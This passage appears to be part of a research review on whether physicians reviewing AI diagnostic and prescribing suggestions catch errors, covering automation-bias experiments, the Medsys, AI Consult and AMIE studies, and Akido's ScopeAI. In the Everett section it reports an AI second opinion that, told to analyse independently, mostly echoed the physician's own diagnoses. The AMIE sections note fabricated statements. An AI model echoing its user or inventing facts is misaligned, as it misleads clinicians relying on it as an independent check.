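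The pilot is weak evidence about physicians. Nine physicians are too few for a separate estimate, and nurses in primary care don't usually make all the diagnoses or choose the treatments alone. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and didn't verify their qualifications. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and only one outside physician reviewed them. The participants couldn't examine a patient or modify a recommendation, whereas a physician who sees a doubtful order can ask a question or correct the dose.

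### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants checked | Share of suggestions that were wrong | Wrong suggestions caught | Good suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Drug doses | 33% | 83% | 29% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnoses | 50% | At most about 62% (estimate) | No figure |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Diagnoses and advice | 52% | 50% | 16.5% |
| Biro and colleagues | Messages to patients | 22% | About 33% | No figure |

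The kind of error probably explains much of the gap. An experienced intensive care physician can recognise an extreme dose of noradrenaline almost at a glance, but when a reply omits the possibility of a blood clot, the physician has to think of it herself. Omissions can't explain the whole gap, though, because most of the primary-care physicians also failed to correct the misspelled drug name, which was visible on the page.

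The physicians in the simulated ward had another advantage. They had to choose their own doses before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. Biro's physicians started with a finished draft, and the pilot's participants saw the recommendation along with the case.

Goddard's results are a reason not to rely too heavily on deciding first. Her GPs also did this, yet wrong advice still seems to have led them to give up about a third of their right answers. That advice contained plausible alternatives rather than extreme doses, so deciding first may help most when the error is large or the physician is sure of her answer.

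The number of decisions could also matter. The physicians in the ward saw one patient at a time, with about seven minutes for each, while Biro's physicians had to get through 18 messages. However, Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and many still made mistakes. In the pilot, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those without a limit accepted 49.5%. The two groups saw different cases, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that more time would solve the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* also calls the evidence on time pressure inconsistent.

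A long queue may still do harm by getting physicians used to good suggestions. Biro's physicians saw the smallest share of errors and caught the fewest, which fits this explanation, but the four experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

Finally, Festor's question, "Would you stop this treatment?", may have made the physicians more alert to danger than a signature button would. But the participants in the pilot also had to explicitly accept or reject every recommendation, and they did no better than chance on the wrong ones.

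None of the studies changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take an experiment in which similar physicians review the same cases, with both extreme and subtle errors, and some of them decide before seeing the AI's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial that instead tested whether behavioural nudges can reduce automation bias.

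### From the experiments to real prescriptions

Between 22% and 52% of the suggestions in these experiments were wrong. Researchers need many errors to get a usable result from a few dozen participants, but clinics would soon stop using a product that was wrong this often. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 LLM outputs linked to the system's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

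Suppose that 42 of every 1,000 staged orders were bad. This is only an illustration, because those outputs were advice rather than orders. The measured rates would then give these results:

| Rates taken from | Bad orders signed, out of 42 | Good orders rejected, out of 958 |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 7 | 278 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 21 | 158 |
| Biro and colleagues | 28 | No figure |

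At the simulated ward's rates, the physician would reject about eight good orders for every bad one. She would be unlikely to keep using such a tool, and if she approved orders more readily to save time, she would probably sign more of the bad ones too. The 83% is therefore optimistic for a clinic where the AI suggests treatments and is usually right.

Physicians could catch more errors in order capture than in any of these experiments, because they have already chosen the drug and the dose. If Ruth's order shows 1,000 milligrams of doxycycline instead of 100, her physician is in much the same position as the physicians who compared an extreme dose with their own. If the software suggests the antibiotic before the physician has decided, she is closer to the position of the participants in the pilot.

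No published experiment seems to have planted errors in an LLM's drug orders and counted how many of the faulty orders physicians signed. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested LLMs as checkers. Its researchers planted 90 errors and other drug-related problems in 40 written cases, then had an LLM help pharmacists find them. The pharmacists were 32% more accurate with the LLM, and with its help they found two thirds of the problems that could cause serious harm. In a clinic where the LLM writes the order, the physician has to catch the LLM's own errors.

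An experiment on staged orders would need an ordinary EHR screen, with its drug list and interaction warnings, and physicians who had conducted the visit themselves. It would also have to include omissions, such as a chest X-ray that the software never staged, because counting only rejected orders would miss them.

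## Does AI with sign-off leave fewer errors than a physician alone?

A physician who misses most of the AI's mistakes may still make fewer errors with it than without it if the AI is rarely wrong. LLM help has raised physicians' scores on written and simulated cases by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. Evidence from real clinics is less encouraging. Experts in Kenya rated the notes of clinicians whose work an LLM had checked higher, but a randomised trial with more than 9,000 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed.

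### The arithmetic

The planted-error experiments measured how often people stop bad proposals. Four numbers give an estimate of how many errors remain after review:

- e, the share of proposals that are wrong
- c, the catch rate
- f, the share of right proposals that the physician rejects
- r, the chance that whatever she chooses instead is wrong

final error rate = e(1 − c) + [ec + (1 − e)f]r

The first term represents the wrong proposals the physician signs. The bracket contains all the proposals she rejects, rightly or not, and multiplying it by r gives the cases where she replaces a proposal with her own mistake.

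Here are two imaginary reviewers, each with 1,000 proposals, e = 4% and r = 5%:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 30% | 83% |
| Right proposals rejected (f) | 5% | 29% |
| Wrong proposals signed | 28.0 | 6.8 |
| Proposals rejected and replaced | 60.0 | 311.6 |
| Wrong replacements | 3.0 | 15.6 |
| Final errors | 31.0 | 22.4 |

These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any product. The strict reviewer's rates come from the simulated intensive care ward. The lenient reviewer's catch rate is close to that of the physicians who checked AI-written messages, but her 5% and the value of r are guesses.

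If the physician gets 5% of her decisions wrong when she works alone, she makes 50 errors per 1,000 decisions. Signing every proposal unread would leave 40. Both reviewers leave fewer errors than that, even the lenient one, who signs seven out of ten bad orders.

That result depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, the lenient reviewer would end up with about 74 errors, compared with 50 if she worked alone. The strict reviewer would end up with 34, still fewer than working alone. The lenient reviewer does better with the AI only if its error rate is below about 6.7%.

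Rejecting proposals reduces errors only if the rejected proposals are wrong more often than their replacements. The lenient reviewer rejects 60 proposals, of which 12 (20%) are wrong. For the strict reviewer the share is about 11%, because she rejects so many correct proposals. If r, the share of replacements that are wrong, were 15%, she would end up with about 53 errors, more than if she had signed every proposal without reading it.

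Using a single value of r also overlooks that cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for the physician too. Neither the software nor the physician has the information that Ruth Keller takes warfarin, so if the physician rejects the doxycycline for some other reason, the drug prescribed instead may interact with the warfarin just as badly.

Suppose the answer she substitutes for the AI's is wrong half the time when the AI was wrong, and 3% of the time when it was right. If she worked alone with those error rates, she would still make about 49 errors per 1,000. The lenient reviewer would now leave 35 errors and the strict one 32. Nearly tripling the catch rate would therefore prevent fewer than four more errors.

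Rejecting a right proposal can also cause more errors than the formula predicts. If several antibiotics would suit Ruth, a physician who rejects one can still prescribe another. But usually only one diagnosis is right, so a physician who rejects it is wrong. At the strict reviewer's rate, that would mean 278 wrong diagnoses per 1,000.

The formula also leaves out missing items, because it counts only proposals.

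### A simulated clinic in Madrid

Most of these numbers for diagnoses come from a trial of Medsys, a Spanish assistant that displays possible diagnoses during a consultation, which Cusacovich and colleagues published in September 2026. Thirteen family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by GPT-4o. A computer randomly assigned each consultation to be held with Medsys's suggestions (140 consultations) or without them (120). After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other family physicians judged them without knowing whether the physician had used Medsys.

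Physicians included the right diagnosis among their three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with Medsys and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points, so the true benefit could be small or large.

Listing three possible diagnoses makes sense if the physician is about to order tests, but a prescription is usually based on the first one. Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 57.0% of consultations with Medsys and 47.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

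Medsys also generated suggestions in the background when physicians couldn't see them. When a suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong answer in 29 of 51 visits, compared with 19 of 47 for physicians who didn't see it.

Physicians would therefore have made many of the same errors without Medsys. At the second group's rate, the first group would have given Medsys's wrong answer about 21 times without seeing it. Seeing it may have misled the physician in the other eight or so cases, but those could also be due to chance (P = 0.09).

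The published totals also allow an estimate of how often physicians got the diagnosis right when Medsys was wrong, which counting only Medsys's own wrong answer would miss. The counts below of right answers and other wrong answers come from subtraction, and assume that a physician whose first diagnosis was right agreed with Medsys whenever Medsys was right.

| First diagnosis | Saw Medsys | Didn't see Medsys |
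|---|---|---|
| **Medsys was wrong** | **51 visits** | **47 visits** |
| Physician gave the same wrong answer | 29 | 19 |
| Physician gave a different wrong answer | 16 | 14 |
| Physician was right | 6 | 14 |
| **Medsys was right** | **89 visits** | **73 visits** |
| Physician was right | 73 | 47 |
| Physician was wrong | 16 | 26 |

When Medsys was right, physicians who saw its output were right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for those who didn't. When Medsys was wrong, the figures were 12% and 30%. The counts are small and the trial didn't test this comparison, but the pattern fits older experiments on automation bias, in which correct advice improved decisions and incorrect advice made them worse.

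The table also shows how misleading a catch rate can be. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion departed from it in 22 of 51 visits, a catch rate of 43%, but in 16 of those 22 they chose another wrong diagnosis. So r was 73%, far above the 5% in the illustration.

Physicians using Medsys put a wrong diagnosis first in 61 visits, while Medsys alone was wrong in 51. This comparison may favour the software, because Medsys could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely, while the physician had only one first choice. In their own analysis, Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians with Medsys and Medsys alone.

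The researchers picked 40 cases for their difficulty, which is probably why r was so high. An ordinary clinic sees many more easy cases, and Medsys may help less there. Physicians did 43.9 points better with Medsys on the hardest quarter of the cases, but 7.7 points worse on the easiest quarter. Those figures exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without Medsys often got wrong. If those physicians got a case wrong through bad luck, it counted as hard, and the physicians with Medsys would tend to look better on it.

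The comparison also favored Medsys because the physicians weren't allowed to use reference works, search the internet or ask colleagues, as they could in a real clinic. With those aids, the physicians without Medsys might have narrowed the gap. The researchers have a tie to the company that makes Medsys, but the data and analysis code are public, so outsiders can check the results.

### Real patients in Kenya

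The largest studies with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a one-year internship. With Penda's software, AI Consult, the clinical officer makes the decision and GPT-4o checks it, which is the reverse of physician sign-off on an AI's proposal.

The check runs whenever the officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to check an infant's heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect, which she said she would have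 missed on any other day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians checked a sample of the records for errors without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

The software prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error, as judged by physician reviewers, fell from about 57% to 49%. However, two reviewers who read the same record agreed only a little more often than chance on whether the treatment was wrong (kappa 0.22).

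The reviewers could judge only what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 for the others. More complete notes can make the same care look better, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the treatment. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

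The benefit of AI Consult depends heavily on how clinicians respond to its alerts. In the first month, clinicians using it left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Their treatment errors were only 4.3% less common, a difference that could be chance. Penda then fixed technical delays, coached its staff and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% without it. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this later period.

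*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, in which 52 clinical officers had access to AI Consult and 51 did not. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

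Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes no effect. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 90 patients with AI Consult and 585 without.

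The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. They estimate that detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

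Experts again rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI Consult. This is consistent with the main result because most of the patients had fevers or infections, and many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. Better prescribing may therefore make no detectable difference after two weeks. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, presumably because they got the medicine they wanted.

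Prescribing changed little in the trial. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had AI Consult and 79% otherwise, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost about four cents.

The clinicians' main failing in the trial was underusing the AI's advice, the opposite of automation bias. The expert panel judged 92% of the sampled red-alert outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may be one reason the benefit was too small to detect.

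A product that proposes orders could have a larger effect than AI Consult, for better or worse. A clinician who ignores a red alert from AI Consult keeps her own decision and loses the benefit of the alert. But if a physician signs a proposed order without reading it, she adopts the AI's decision and exposes her patient to any error in it.

### Written cases

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Its data date from November 2023 to April 2024, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave 92 physicians five written cases based on real patients, with the information revealed in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those with only conventional resources scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points.

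Graders gave points for good answers but took none away for bad ones, so a physician could raise her score by adding GPT-4's ideas even if some were wrong. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length cut the difference to 3.7 points. A separate rating of harm, which matters more than the main score for judging a safeguard, showed almost no difference. Graders thought 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

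GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. But the researchers explain why a physician should be able to improve on an LLM's plan. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans may be enough for someone close to death. The physician may know which describes her patient even if nobody has written it down. She has no such advantage with a written case, because she and the LLM read the same text.

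In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that compares its own analysis with the clinician's and points out where the two differ. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others answered first and then decided whether to revise.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
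| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The differences among the last three rows were not statistically significant. The 75% is the average of the second-opinion group's first answers, not the score of a separate group. Those physicians had the AI's analysis but also a second look at the case, which might have helped by itself.

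Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's second opinion and fell in 12, so the AI helped about four times as often as it hurt. The scoring measured the quality of the answers, not the harm they might cause, so these counts don't show whether the 12 declines could have caused more harm than the 52 improvements prevented.

The second opinion was also less independent than it should have been. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI had already seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. The AI had been told to analyse the case independently. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation may be trusting an AI that has only repeated her mistake.

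Physicians also sometimes corrected the AI. In one case, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4 °F. A participant objected, and the AI corrected its account.

Physicians with AI did not do significantly better than the AI alone in any of these trials. The trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the physician's judgement, and they tested LLMs on cases where somebody else had gathered the information or was still gathering it. Still, they provide little evidence that a physician's review reliably improves an LLM's answer. The evidence that AI improves on an unaided physician is stronger.

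### The cost of review

Checking takes time, but the amount varied between studies. Consultations averaged 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with Medsys. In Goh and colleagues' study, physicians spent about two extra minutes per case with GPT-4. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, but in the later randomised trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

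Those 3.4 extra minutes per visit amount to about 48 minutes of clinician time for each treatment error prevented. This estimate is rough because it applies a difference between medians to every visit, and because the same minutes also prevented some diagnostic errors.

Correcting an AI's draft reply to a patient can take longer than writing one from scratch, according to researchers at Dartmouth. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes their analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care physicians. They compared AI drafts with what clinicians wrote and found that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

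In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked the woman whether she could be pregnant. The draft saved no time because the physician had to read it, reject it and write a new reply.

The researchers measured how much editing the drafts needed, but not how long it took. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft is much help only if the physician has to change less than 30% of it. He says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on short messages. Training the models on physicians' own style cut the editing needed by 26%, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this reduces physicians' workload.

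A staged order is shorter than a message, and correcting a misheard dose may take only a few seconds, but replacing a wrong diagnosis means working out the case again from the patient's symptoms. In the illustration, the strict reviewer rejects about 252 more proposals than the lenient one and prevents about nine more errors, or one for every 29 extra rejections. If each rejection takes a minute, preventing one more error takes nearly half an hour. A clinic might gladly spend that time to keep a patient with a severe penicillin allergy from getting amoxicillin, but not to correct the number of refills.

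## What changes when the physician who signs was not in the visit?

In asynchronous review, the physician checks the AI's proposal against a transcript and a summary, neither of which includes facts that nobody asked about. When Google simulated this arrangement, the reviewing physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them, and each review took about 60% as long as a full consultation.

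The main commercial example is ScopeAI. Its maker, the Los Angeles company Akido, runs clinics and sends medical teams to homeless encampments.

### A visit with ScopeAI

A medical assistant or community health worker sits with the patient and reads questions from a tablet or laptop. ScopeAI transcribes the answers and uses them to choose further questions. It then writes a summary, a likely diagnosis with two or three alternatives, its reasons, and proposed tests and prescriptions. A physician reviews this later, usually the same day, according to LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?*. She can approve the prescriptions, change them, or arrange to see the patient if the case is complex.

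Akido demonstrated ScopeAI with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing. After several follow-up questions, ScopeAI suggested chronic bronchitis or COPD, a disease that narrows the airways, and proposed a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an albuterol inhaler. These are sensible suggestions, but heart failure also makes people breathless, and a physician in the room would probably have checked for it by listening to her chest and looking for swollen ankles.

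Akido's street teams in Los Angeles County began using ScopeAI in 2023 and had seen more than 5,000 patients with it by early 2026. In July, Akido (2026) announced that it was expanding the system across its 100 clinics, virtual care and field teams, with "access to a population of 1 million patients". That figure measures how many people the network could serve, not how many it has treated with ScopeAI or how many visits took place without a physician. One of Akido's street physicians uses ScopeAI herself in encampments, so at least some visits have a physician present.

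### What the absent physician can't check

Suppose a health worker with ScopeAI had seen Ruth Keller. Unless the worker knew how to use a stethoscope, nobody would have heard the crackles on the right side of her chest. The physician would read about a cough and four days of fever, which could mean pneumonia or bronchitis, and bronchitis usually needs no antibiotic. The physician could order a chest X-ray, but Ruth would have to travel to get it.

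The physician also misses how the patient speaks and behaves. If a man pauses for a long time before saying he takes his tablets, the transcript may include only the "yes". The health worker may notice the pause, and a worker who knows him from the shelter may understand it better than a hurried doctor would. But the physician learns of it only if the worker adds it to the record.

For a physician who was not in the visit, the hardest missing information to recover is what nobody asked the patient. Brett Feldman, who directs the street medicine programme at the University of Southern California, described a homeless patient with scabies, a skin infestation, in a CalMatters article republished by LAist. Feldman would normally have prescribed a shampoo or body wash, but this patient had no access to a shower. He chose tablets instead, with one dose immediately and another a week later. Then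 he had to decide whether to hand over the second dose at once and risk its loss or theft, send the patient to a pharmacy, or try to find him again in a week.

A physician reviewing that case from a summary might see scabies and a standard treatment, and find nothing to correct. Feldman argues that neither an AI nor a doctor who hadn't met the patient could have made the decision. That seems too strong, because the software could ask every homeless patient about showers and storage. But somebody has to think of each question beforehand, whereas Feldman could see how his patient lived.

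### How much time is left for review?

MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that, according to Akido, its doctors could see four to five times as many patients with ScopeAI. If their working hours stay the same, each patient gets a fifth to a quarter as much physician time.

Suppose a physician works eight hours and used to spend 20 minutes on each patient, including paperwork. She saw 24 patients a day. With four times as many she has 96, and five minutes for each. Some of them will be complex cases that she has to see herself, and those visits use up time from the same eight hours. If she sees a share q of the patients for 20 minutes each, the time t left for each of the others follows from

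20q + (1 − q)t = 5

If the reviewing physician sees 10% of the patients herself, she has 3.3 minutes to review each of the others. At 20% she has 1.25 minutes, and at 25% she has none. This time pressure gives her a reason to sign a doubtful case rather than call the patient in.

Akido's executives have since given lower figures. Karthik Murali, who heads its programmes for vulnerable patients, told CalMatters that each street physician's caseload had risen from about 200 patients to about 350. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Based Platform Supports Community Health Workers in Street Medicine Program* (2026), Matt Siegler, the chief network officer, claimed 2.5 to 3 times as many patients per provider.

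| Akido's claim | Increase in patients per physician | Minutes per patient, if it was 20 before |
|---|---|---|
| To MIT Technology Review, September 2025 | 4 to 5 times | 4 to 5 |
| Murali, early 2026 | 1.75 times | 11.4 |
| Siegler, February 2026 | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.7 to 8 |

The claims may count different things, since a caseload is the number of patients a physician is responsible for, not the number she deals with in a day. Short reviews could also be good enough. Murali says the physicians save time on routine questions and paperwork, and if those used to take 15 of the 20 minutes, a five-minute review leaves as much time for thinking as before. But the physician now has to read what the patient used to tell her.

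In July 2026, Akido instead emphasised "five times more face-to-face patient time per visit" and a real doctor who spends longer with each patient. This is hard to reconcile with the original claim, because a physician who has five minutes per patient could only have five times as much face-to-face time as before if she used to spend a minute or less with each one. The extra time may be with the medical assistant, or the company may now be describing visits that the physician attends.

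### Akido's evidence

In tests on historical data before launch, ScopeAI's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis at least 92% of the time, according to the company. If those data came from ordinary visits, a clinician had already chosen the questions, so the tests wouldn't show whether ScopeAI asks the right ones.

By early 2026, Akido was claiming 99% diagnostic accuracy for ScopeAI. What that figure means depends on who decided which diagnosis was right. If the physician decided after reading ScopeAI's suggestions, automation bias would raise the score, because every wrong diagnosis she accepted would count as correct. Akido has also tested the system against 203,000 clinical encounters, but its July announcement gives no accuracy figure from that test.

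No study had compared ScopeAI visits with ordinary ones when MIT Technology Review reported on the system, and none seems to have appeared since. In July, the company reported that 63% of its street patients were still in care after six months and that they used emergency departments 55% less than "national rates". Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* had earlier reported 70% retention at six months and a 40% reduction in emergency visits "in some areas". Without a similar group of patients who had ordinary visits, we can't tell from these numbers what ScopeAI contributed. The street teams also go out to find patients and track their needs over time, which could keep people out of hospital whatever software the teams use.

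### Faster treatment or a second-class service?

The best argument for ScopeAI is faster treatment for opioid addiction. Akido says homeless patients get a prescription for addiction medication within about 24 hours, and it told Fierce Healthcare that treatment can start within four hours of first contact. Getting an ordinary appointment may take days or weeks. These drugs substantially reduce deaths, so a long wait could be fatal. Eight in ten of the people Akido's programme cares for have a substance use disorder.

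An absent physician also misses less here than with Ruth's cough, because the diagnosis depends largely on what patients say about their drug use. She still needs somebody to ask when the patient last took an opioid, because buprenorphine, a common treatment, can cause sudden withdrawal if the patient takes it too soon after another opioid.

A physician on a video call could ask that question herself and prescribe just as quickly, but often none is available. In a University of California, San Francisco survey that CalMatters cites, only 39% of homeless Californians had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had gone without medical care they needed in the previous six months. For many of them, the realistic alternative to ScopeAI is not seeing a physician.

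Critics object that poorer patients are getting the less tested arrangement. Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, wrote in the Guardian that "we should not experiment on patients who are unhoused." Feldman adds that errors can do more harm to homeless patients, who may have no easy way to contact the doctor if a drug makes them ill. This matters especially for asynchronous review, because a patient's complaint can alert the physician to a mistake she missed.

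Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California Health Care Foundation investment fund, argues that if providers for the poor don't take part, the benefits will go to wealthy communities. But she also warns that software that works well for patients in Los Angeles may do worse in the Bay Area.

Akido and its critics disagree partly because Akido compares ScopeAI with a long wait, while the critics compare it with a doctor who meets the patient. ScopeAI can help people who had no doctor even if it is worse than an ordinary visit, but if it replaces visits they would otherwise have had, Akido would need to show that the care is as good. Expanding to ordinary clinics might weaken the charge that only the poor get this kind of care, but not if clinic patients have a physician in the room and homeless patients don't.

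### Google's simulation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of asynchronous review. It used a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. The patient types to AMIE directly, with no medical assistant. AMIE asks about symptoms but must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice, and a separate program checks each reply for both. AMIE then writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

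The reviewing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They went through each scenario once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under some physician supervision). Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Experienced primary-care physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or AMIE had done the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

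| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

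AMIE did best on most measures, but the human clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing patients by text or in withholding their conclusions. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge how the clinicians perform in practice. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, which funded the study.

AMIE's interviews still missed about a third of the warning signs on the scenarios' checklists. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every item on such a list, and raters thought only 6.7% of AMIE's cases gave the reviewer too little information to decide. The actors made the task easier because they could report some findings that a real patient would need an examination to discover.

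The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. This agrees with the trials in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. Part of the decline may be regression to the mean, since a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also had no special training, and they may have disagreed with the raters about what a good answer was. But they reliably corrected statements that AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up plans. Nobody planted errors in this study, so it doesn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

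Reviewing a case from AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. A physician could therefore handle about 1.7 times as many patients in the same hours (1/0.6), close to the rise in caseload that Murali reported but far below Akido's original claim. To handle four times as many, the reviewers would have had to work more than twice as fast as they did. Practice and shorter notes might speed up review, since AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' and reviewers found the work demanding. But typed consultations are probably slower than spoken ones, so the reduction in physician time compared with an ordinary visit could be smaller than 40%.

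In interviews, some reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. Their only options were the message and the follow-up consultation, even if a single question to the patient might have been enough.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has since tested AMIE with real patients, but not with a physician who signs off remotely. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live. The patients then had their ordinary appointments, for which their clinicians received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's possible diagnoses. The study had no comparison group without AMIE.

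The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but in three cases they spoke to the patient. One asked more about the symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. A physician who was not in the visit could have done this only later, and only if she noticed the problem in the transcript.

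AMIE included the final diagnosis in its top three suggestions for 75% of the 98 patients who went to their appointments, and ranked it first for 56%. Akido's 92% and 99% come from different patients and perhaps looser definitions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The 75% may be somewhat too high, because for 52 patients no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list first.

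Raters who didn't know who had written each treatment plan found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. This fits Feldman's account of the patient without a shower, although the clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient and, in many cases, reading AMIE's summary.

In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they had no chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. They could still question the patient, but a physician who approves a plan remotely without reading the transcript has no other basis for judging it.

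In two further cases, the patient's real concern differed from the complaint on file and involved pregnancy or mental health, so the researchers had to exclude the patient. Brodeur and colleagues admitted only established patients of the clinic who spoke mainly English, used its online portal and had a computer rather than just a phone. These criteria would rule out many of the people Akido's street teams treat.

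## What makes a physician's review catch more errors?

In a 2026 randomised trial, physicians scored about eight percentage points higher on written cases when the AI's advice came with a traffic-light signal and an accuracy figure. The evidence for other remedies is weaker. Some are supported only by argument, and links to sources may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### A warning light next to the advice

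Qazi and colleagues ran this trial after their earlier one showed that planted errors could still mislead physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases, each with a recommendation from GPT-5.1 that the physician could open. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as well as a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

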